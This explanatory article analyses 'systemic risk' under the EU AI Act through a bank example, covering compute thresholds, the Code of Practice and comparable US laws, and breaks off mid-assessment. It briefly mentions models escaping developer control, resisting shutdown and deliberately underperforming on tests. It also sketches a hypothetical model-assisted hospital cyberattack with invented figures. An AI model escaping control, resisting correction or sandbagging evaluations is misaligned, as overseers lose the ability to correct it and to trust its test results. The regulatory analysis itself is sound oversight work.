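# Systemic risk under the EU AI Act and its assessment use case by use case

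## What the AI Act regulates, and who answers for what

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on those models. The companies that supply these models must assess and reduce that risk. Most organisations that use AI instead assess risk one use case at a time, where a use case is one AI system with one purpose, in one setting, affecting a known group of people.

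### A bank with three tools and one model

Suppose a bank in the EU uses three AI systems. A chatbot answers customers' questions about their accounts. A screening tool ranks people who apply for jobs at the bank. A credit assistant scores loan applications and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. All three send their text to the same language model, which an outside company owns and runs on its own servers. The bank's engineers built the chatbot and the credit assistant, and a recruitment-software firm built the screening tool.

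Legally, the bank's three tools are AI systems built on one general-purpose AI model, which the bank does not own. A general-purpose AI model, under Article 3(63), "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. An AI system, under Article 3(1), is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of both definitions. In practice, a system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as the bank's instructions to the model, the customer records it can look up, the loan officer's screen, and the rule that a human signs off every refusal.

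The outside company is the model provider. The recruitment-software firm is a downstream provider, the Act's term for a firm that builds an AI system around a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. The bank is the deployer of all three tools because it uses them under its own authority.

The bank is also the downstream provider of two of these systems. Under Article 3(3), a firm that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and "putting into service" includes supply for the firm's own use. The bank therefore has a provider's duties for the credit assistant even if it never sells the system. A customer who types a question into the chatbot at home has no role under the Act, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market, and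 deployers outside the EU if people use the output inside it.

### What counts as risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. Both matter at the bank. A chatbot that often quotes the wrong card fee does small harm that is easy to correct. A credit assistant that occasionally rejects a creditworthy borrower does harm less often, but the harm is more severe for the person concerned.

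The definition of risk in Article 3(2) gives no formula for combining probability and severity, so one firm may multiply numerical estimates while another places each use on a grid of low, medium and high. It also doesn't specify whether to assess harm from a single tool or from every use of the same model. An error that affects one applicant in a thousand looks small when one tool is assessed, but larger across every lender that runs the same model. The rest of the Act addresses scale by attaching some duties to a system's purpose and others to a model.

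### Duties that follow a system's purpose

The European Commission's overview of the purpose-based rules, *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work. The bank's screening tool would probably be banned, however accurate it was, if it judged candidates' moods from their faces in a video interview.

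A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product regulated by EU safety law, or be such a product itself, if that law requires an outside body to check the product. It may also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software and credit scoring, which cover two of the bank's three tools.

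A system on the Annex III list is exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. The bank's tools for ranking applicants and scoring borrowers almost certainly would not, because they profile people, that is, automatically evaluate their personal characteristics. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that does this is always high-risk.

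The chatbot is a level lower, among systems subject to transparency duties. People must know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Below that level the Act imposes little. Every provider and deployer, whatever the system's purpose, has a light duty to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with the systems. Until July 2026 firms had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The current Article 4 requires only measures to support its development and expressly does not require any individual to reach a particular level.

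### Duties that follow the model

A separate chapter of the Act deals with general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and give downstream providers the information they need to build on it. Under *Article 51*, annotated on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its provider must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the providers concerned have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code through which they can show compliance.

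A model classified as having systemic risk keeps that status whatever a customer does with it, even in a poetry app. A credit-scoring system can be high-risk even if it runs on a simple statistical formula learned from past loans. Such a system poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, because it involves no general-purpose model. The bank's credit assistant may fall under both sets of rules, with the bank responsible for the assistant as a high-risk system and the outside company responsible for the model.

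### Where the two sets of duties fail to meet

The AI Act attaches systemic risk to the model and makes the model's provider responsible for assessing it. Deployers have no general duty to do so. Deployers of high-risk systems will have other duties, but these apply to one system at a time. For example, a bank that uses AI to score credit will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

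Firms have good reason to organise their risk work in the same way. A system's legal category depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) ties to the specific context and conditions of use, so a firm needs a list of its uses to know its duties. Harm also depends on the setting. The bank can find out whether a clumsy summary leads to a lost job or only an extra phone call, which the model company mostly cannot. The bank, in turn, cannot test the model in depth or retrain it as the model company can, so each duty falls to a party able to carry it out.

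Neither the model company nor the bank has to examine the combined effect of a model update across the bank's tools. If an update made the model treat gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability, the screening tool would move some applicants down the list and the credit assistant would mark some borrowers a little lower. Each change might stay within the limits that the bank set for that tool, and the bank would not have to record that both changes have the same cause or that they may affect the same people. The model company could detect the shift in general terms without knowing that this bank, or forty others, used the model in lending decisions.

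One part of the high-risk rules might cover such problems. Providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines to include use that results from interaction with other AI systems. But the use must also depart from the system's intended purpose, and in the example both tools are doing exactly what the bank built or bought them for. Article 9(3) further limits risk management to risks that the system's design, or better technical information about it, could reasonably reduce. A fault in a shared outside model does not clearly fit that description. It is also uncertain whether the same fault would count as a systemic risk on the model company's side, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can pick up a prejudice about employment gaps.

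### Who supervises

Supervision is similarly divided. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. This division is harder to apply when a company makes a model and also sells a finished system built on it, such as a customer-service assistant.

The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled that case in favour of the AI Office. Under Article 75(1) in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* prints beside the new one, let the office monitor and supervise such systems only if the same provider developed both the model and the system, and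 did not make that power exclusive. The AI Office also gains sole competence over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

Four kinds of system built by a model's own provider stay outside the AI Office's competence:

- AI in products under the EU safety laws of Annex I
- AI in critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III)
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide
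- AI for the administration of justice

The rule on deployers matters more to the bank. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the provider's group. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, state that other deployers "should remain subject to national supervision and enforcement". This wording is from the version that Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

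If the bank replaced the chatbot it built with one from the model company, the AI Office would supervise the company as the chatbot's provider and a national authority would supervise the bank as its deployer. With its current tools, the bank deals only with national authorities, though probably more than one. Article 74(6) puts financial supervisors in charge of high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, which includes the credit assistant but probably not a tool for hiring staff. A single defect in the shared model could concern the Commission, a financial supervisor and a general market surveillance authority, each responsible for a different part of it.

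### When the duties apply

The omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also changed the AI Act's deadlines. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, records its publication on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, by sixteen months because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the deadline for older models, which comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated law.

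| Date | What applies | Effect in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first eight prohibitions | All the companies, the bank included |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | The model company |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency rules | The model company; the bank, for its chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition (sexual deepfakes without consent, child sexual abuse material); marking of generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | The bank, if its chatbot is that old |
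| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | The model company, if its model is that old |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | The bank and the recruitment-software firm |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None of the three tools |

In December 2026, the Commission can already demand information from a model provider, test the model, order measures to reduce risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, though it describes technical talks with providers as its first tool. The bank's assessments of its hiring and credit tools are still voluntary preparation under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but data protection law already applies to those tools.

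Some of that preparation may never become compulsory. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already in service before the rules for it start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A credit assistant that the bank launches in November 2027 and then leaves unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Leaving it unchanged may be difficult if the underlying model belongs to someone else, who may replace it with a new version. Article 111 contains no test for whether a new model in an old tool is a significant design change.

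## Deciding whether a risk is systemic under the law

The company that supplies the bank's model has to assess systemic risks only if the model belongs to the class that Article 51 describes. Even then, it has to assess only the risks that fit the definition in Article 3(65). The test for the model and the test for each risk are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "high-impact capabilities".

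### The definition as a test

A risk is systemic under Article 3(65) if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society at large.
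3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

The first condition excludes the most. A serious risk fails it if a much weaker model poses the same risk to the same degree.

The negative effects in the second condition may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for the harm to happen. The wording does not make clear whether harm to fundamental rights, for example, is itself an impact on the market, or whether the provider must also find an economic effect.

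The third condition requires only that the impact *can* spread. A model that thousands of software firms use through a programming interface easily meets this condition.

The bank could not apply this test by studying its own screening tool alone. It might find that the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave, but it would also need to know whether weaker models do the same and how many other products use the model behind the tool. The model company is better placed to find out both.

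### Which models carry the duties

Most providers come under Article 51 because of the amount of computation used to train their models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

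A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the European Commission (2025) expects them to estimate the total the run will use before it starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. Once a model is in this class, its provider has the same duties whether or not the model is released as open source.

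The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and would normally use benchmark results, achieved or forecast, to show that the model is well behind the most capable models. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted it.

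The European Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards, existing or planned, as a ground for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that high-impact capabilities alone should not determine a model's class, partly because a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission's position on safeguards is stronger. Article 55 obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks, and a provider that could leave the regime by mitigating them would no longer have to check that its safeguards still worked.

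The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as equivalent to the most advanced ones, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
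- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the internal market through its reach
- the number of registered end users

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A mid-sized model inside thousands of office products could therefore be designated even if it was cheap to train. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

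### Estimating training compute

For many dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Roughly two of the six operations are in the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The other four are in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters.

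Suppose the model company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is 10% below the threshold. The company then has it write 6 trillion tokens of practice problems with solutions, keeps the best tenth, and trains the model further on that tenth. If such data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all of it, including the part that the company threw away. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so the calculation continues:

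- Generating 6 trillion tokens: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training on 0.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (0.6 × 10^12) = 0.36 × 10^24 FLOP

The total comes to 10.56 × 10^24. The Commission wants two significant figures, so the company would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and notify.

Providers may leave out computation used for evaluating the model, for failed experiments, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore have much of a large model's skill and stay below the threshold. The Commission can use its power to designate in such cases.

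The formula does not suit every design. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the average share of that speed the chips reach. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of it, would need about 26 days for the first 9.0 × 10^24 operations. An auditor can use the same calculation to check a reported figure quickly.

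The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 11.7 × 10^24, which is over the threshold. A provider whose model is below the threshold must keep counting its compute throughout the model's life, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

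Many firms fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission, it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

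For the model in the worked example, a third of the original training compute is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the recruitment-software firm fine-tuned that model on a billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements, it would use 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.006% of the original training compute, so it would remain a downstream provider. A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is classified as having systemic risk. For other models it should use a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

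A firm that passes the one-third mark with a model classified as having systemic risk takes on the full set of duties, including notification. With any other general-purpose model, the firm has duties only for its modification; for example, it must document the new training data. Who controls the model's weights (its learned values) may also matter. If the firm fine-tunes through the model company's interface and the weights never leave that company's servers, the modification might count as the model company's own.

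The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is also a poor measure of changes to a model's safety, because a short round of fine-tuning can undo much of its safety training. The one-third rule is only indicative, so a firm that removed a model's refusals to help with weapons could not safely assume that using little compute exempts it from a provider's obligations.

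### A threshold under strain

The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold comes partly from the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security. In a statement attached to the chapter, available with the text as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models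 would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report on an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk.

The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a higher compute threshold would suit the EU's drive to simplify its digital rules, while a lower one would account for developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which can build strong models with less computation. These arguments conflict because training compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, more models pass 10^25 without being among the most capable, and some models below it become as capable as those legislators had in mind.

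Until the threshold changes, the law has to rely on companies contesting their classification to exclude models that exceed the threshold but do not pose systemic risk. The European Commission does not regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level and will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company in the worked example, whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a plausible case in December 2026 if the model's benchmark results were clearly behind those of the leading models. It would still have to comply until the Commission agreed.

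### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice turns the definition into a working method for the providers that sign it. Appendix 1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which are the three conditions of Article 3(65). It then adds six "contributing characteristics":

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows with the model's capabilities or appears only at the frontier.
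- **Reach-dependent:** it grows as more people and firms use the model.
- **High velocity:** it can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- **Hard to reverse:** the damage is permanent or takes extraordinary effort to repair.
- **Asymmetric:** a few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

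The Code sets no minimum number of contributing characteristics and gives them no weights. They inform the judgment, which still depends on the three essential characteristics.

Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic when they list a model's risks. The first is that the model contributes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to build. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, where the model helps with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

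Beyond these four, a signatory has to look for other risks among five broad types, which match the five interests in Article 3(65). The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The Code also lists discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate" (produce false statements) as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory therefore has to consider bias but may conclude that it does not amount to a systemic risk in its model. Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental rights gap because they expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four named risks.

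The European Commission states that only harmonised standards, the official European technical standards, create a presumption of conformity with the Act. Signing the Code does not, contrary to what Hacker and colleagues write. Adherence to the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but it does not shift the burden of proof.

### Three readings of "specific"

The word "specific" mostly determines how narrow the definition is. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it, which can be called the category, level and presence readings.

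On the category reading, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole type, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, is specific to the most advanced models. Older models can already help with both, so hardly any type of risk would qualify. This reading would exclude even cyber offence, which the Code lists as a systemic risk.

Under the level reading, a risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. For example, an old chatbot may repeat textbook chemistry, while a frontier model may guide an inexperienced attacker past the steps where most attempts fail. Both models pose the same type of risk, but the frontier model increases it enough to make it systemic. If the two models were about equally dangerous, the risk would not be systemic, however high it was.

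On the presence reading, a risk passes if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models have it too. Writing fluent text would count as such a capability, so almost every serious risk from a language model would pass.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading as open as the presence reading but conclude that the level reading prevails. The level reading fits Article 3(2), which defines risk by probability and severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They note against the presence reading that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The Commission's guidelines and the Code's list of dangerous capabilities also suggest that more advanced capabilities are needed.

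Their conclusion is persuasive, and the Code's wording also supports it. Two of the four named risks, the one on weapons and the one on cyberattacks, include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes a difference of degree. But under the level reading, a provider still has to decide how large a difference is significant and what baseline to measure it against, and no text settles either question. The baseline could be last year's leading model, a small model on sale today, or a world without language models. If the baseline moved up each year, the measured difference would shrink while the danger stayed the same, so an assessment should state which baseline it uses and why.

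### The case against the definition, and for it

Hacker and colleagues think the law should not tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point out that less advanced models also cause harm, such as image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of real people. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification because competitors have overtaken it, even if just as many people use it for the same purposes. If progress plateaued, it would become unclear which models are the most advanced.

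Hacker and colleagues also object to the condition about the EU market. This condition probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market. Discrimination and damage to democratic debate are grave harms even if their economic effects are diffuse. Under the current law, they would read "Union market" broadly, as a market that fundamental rights help to constitute, so that a serious violation of those rights is an impact on it. In a future revision, they would delete the condition. The broad reading fits the text better than a narrow one, since Article 3(65) lists negative effects on fundamental rights as a cause of market impact.

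The narrow definition has practical merits. The duties of classification are expensive, and the threshold lets a small company calculate for itself, early on, that it will probably avoid them. The AI Office has limited staff and can examine a dozen providers more thoroughly than hundreds. In their statement (Future of Life Institute copy), the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They want the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks at that frontier. Other laws, including the AI Act's high-risk rules and the law against discrimination, cover some of the risks that the narrow definition leaves out.

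Hacker and colleagues accept most of these reasons but draw a different conclusion. A legislator can spare small firms and concentrate enforcement by limiting which *models* carry duties, using a compute threshold, a benchmark score or the size of the provider. It does not also have to define the *risk* so that weaker models cannot pose it. At present, even the largest providers, whose models clearly belong to the class, can leave a serious risk out of their systemic-risk assessments because older models pose it equally. If the law defined the risk separately from the class, they would have to assess it, and the number of companies under the duties would stay the same.

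The separation would reduce clarity somewhat. A provider would lose its main reason for ending an assessment early, and would need another way to decide which of the many harms connected with a widely used model deserve a full assessment.

### Three risks put to the test

**Help with large cyberattacks.** A frontier model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks can give a criminal group abilities that an older model cannot, so the risk is specific on the level reading. An attack on hospitals or power grids would harm public safety and security and cause economic damage. Coding assistants and other products built on the model also have this capability unless safeguards block it. The risk is therefore systemic except on the category reading, which excludes it because weaker models can also help with some attacks. Signatories of the Code have to assess the risk in any case.

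**Discrimination in hiring.** Suppose many recruitment tools run on one model that ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. The last two conditions are easily met, because the bias would pass into every tool built on the model, affect a fundamental right, and distort the labour market by keeping people out of jobs that suit them. The European Commission explicitly includes risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must take measures against threats to those rights.

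Specificity is harder to establish because the studies that Hacker and colleagues review have mixed results. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but one study found that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations even when the model avoids prejudiced statements, increased with size in two model families. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

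That argument is open to challenge because reach already counts towards the second condition. If it also counted towards the first, any popular model would meet it, whether or not the model's capabilities made the bias worse. One could reply that firms let a model rank applicants because it is so capable. To settle the matter, a provider could give its own model and some weaker ones the same CVs under different names and compare the gaps in ranking.

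**False statements by chatbots.** More advanced models generally make fewer false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and its successor GPT-4 in 29%. If each false statement did the same harm as before, the risk would have fallen by more than a quarter. Each one would have to do about 38% more harm for the newer model to pose an equal risk, and significantly more than that for the risk to be systemic. This is possible, because a more capable model writes more convincingly and may cite plausible but misleading sources, so people act on its errors more often. Hacker and colleagues see this as at best "a narrow road" to recognizing false statements as a systemic risk.

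The table shows whether each risk meets the condition of specificity under the three readings.

| Risk | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with large cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination in hiring | No | Disputed | Yes |
| False statements by chatbots | No | Probably not | Yes |

Some risks that are not systemic are still covered by other rules. The high-risk duties will apply to the recruitment tools from December 2027, whatever model they use. The bank's chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the AI Act contains little that addresses its false statements beyond the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

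### How other laws draw the line

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also contains the term "systemic risks" but no definition of it. Article 34 has a list instead, which Hacker and colleagues summarise in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
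- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being

The DSA's duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies need not show that a risk is specific to the most advanced technology or affects the market. The DSA's list of risks explicitly includes discrimination, and its elections category covers false statements about a candidate or a polling date. The DSA covers such statements by a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine, so it does not cover the bank's chatbot.

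When a large search engine answers questions with a general-purpose model, both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties by managing risks under the DSA, unless "significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge in the model. The search engine's DSA assessment would cover false answers about an election, but it might well not cover the model's ability to help someone make a pathogen. The company would then have to assess that risk under the AI Act.

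Hacker and colleagues think the presumption is sound only if the DSA assessment also examines how the platform and the model worsen each other's risks. A recommendation system can spread one biased or invented answer to millions of people, and testing the model alone would not reveal that.

Financial law deals with system-wide risk, the breakdown of a whole system rather than of one part. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The disruption can come from any source, so a small bank or a shared payment service would count if its failure could bring down others. The bank's shared model could pose such a risk without meeting Article 3(65), for instance if forty lenders relied on an ordinary model and it failed for all of them on the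 same morning.

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is narrower than the EU definition in most respects. It applies to models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU threshold. A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model:

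- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the Californian definition.

The single-incident wording excludes most cumulative harm, which is serious only when the effects of many uses are added together. Suppose a biased model causes 100,000 applicants to miss out on one job interview each. Neither state law would treat this as a catastrophic risk, since there is no single incident, nobody dies, and the conduct is not on the list.

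SB 53 does not define "single incident", which leaves some cases unclear. If an AI agent acting without oversight stole $1,000 from each of two million accounts, a court could treat the $2 billion loss as one incident with one cause or as two million small ones.

Article 3(65) has no such limit. Many small harms can add up to a significant impact on the EU market, and the part of the definition about reach seems to allow them to be added together. The 100,000 lost interviews could therefore count in the EU, provided the bias behind them was significantly worse in the most advanced models than in the rest.

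## How model providers assess systemic risk before and after release

Once the company that supplies the bank's model has notified the Commission, it must find, estimate and judge the model's systemic risks. Article 55 states this duty in a few lines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the detailed procedure, and its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments for providers that sign.

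Suppose the model company signs the Code, and one of its worries is an attack on hospitals. In this scenario, a criminal group with modest skills uses a coding assistant built on the model to break into records software that many regional hospitals share, then demands a ransom. The figures below are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

### The timetable

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The company must then check at least once a year whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

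Throughout development, model providers run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute. They must carry out a full systemic risk assessment before release and repeat it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. They must also generally repeat it every six months for their most capable models.

### Finding the risks

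The company identifies risks in two ways. It searches openly for risks that might be systemic, using past incidents, research and lessons from earlier models, and then examines the characteristics and sources of each. The bias in ranking job applicants would come up in this search. The company must also include the four risks that every signatory has to treat as systemic. One of these is cyber offence, which covers the hospital attack, so the company cannot drop that risk at this stage.

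Individual uses already matter at this stage, mostly through the number of users. The Code's list of risk sources includes how many businesses and end users a model has, counting people who use a product built on the model. The bank's customers therefore count, even though they have no contract with the model provider. The list also includes interactions with other AI systems and use of the model for tasks it does badly. A provider has to consider these sources without going through its customers' uses one by one.

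The company then writes scenarios for each risk. Under the Code, providers decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A usable scenario specifies who acts, through which product, against whom, and at which step the model makes a difference. In the hospital case, the group can run known attack tools but cannot find new flaws, and the assistant supplies that skill.

### Testing the model as people will use it

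Before testing, the company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as how often criminals attack hospitals, what the attacks cost, and what rival models can do. Comparing its model with rivals also helps the company decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, which Article 3(65) requires of a systemic risk.

The tests must bring out the model's full capabilities, which the Code calls elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who would misuse the model. It also requires them to match the "expected use context", for example by giving the model the same tools and surrounding software it will have in real products. Suppose the model completes 12 of 100 practice intrusions in a plain chat window, but 46 with a coding assistant's tools and time for repeated attempts. The second figure is the relevant one for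 the hospital scenario because that scenario involves a coding assistant.

Testers must also guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. They get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

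The duty to match the use context covers only integrations that the company plans or considers for its own model, and those it knows of for similar models if it cannot exclude a similar use. The company may not know about the bank's credit assistant, with its instructions and customer records. This matters more for harm from ordinary use, where a bank's instructions may determine whether a bias in the model affects a loan, than for the hospital attack, where testers can build a criminal's likely setup themselves.

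### From test results to an estimate of harm

After testing a model, the company traces how the model's abilities could lead to harm, a step called risk modelling. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm, which a test score alone does not measure. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

Suppose 40 groups a year try this kind of attack with the model's help, and each successful attack costs €25 million. The company compares how often it expects these groups to succeed with the model and without it.

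| Situation | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5% | 2 | None |
| Model with safeguards | 7.5% | 3 | €25 million |
| Model without safeguards | 20% | 8 | €150 million |

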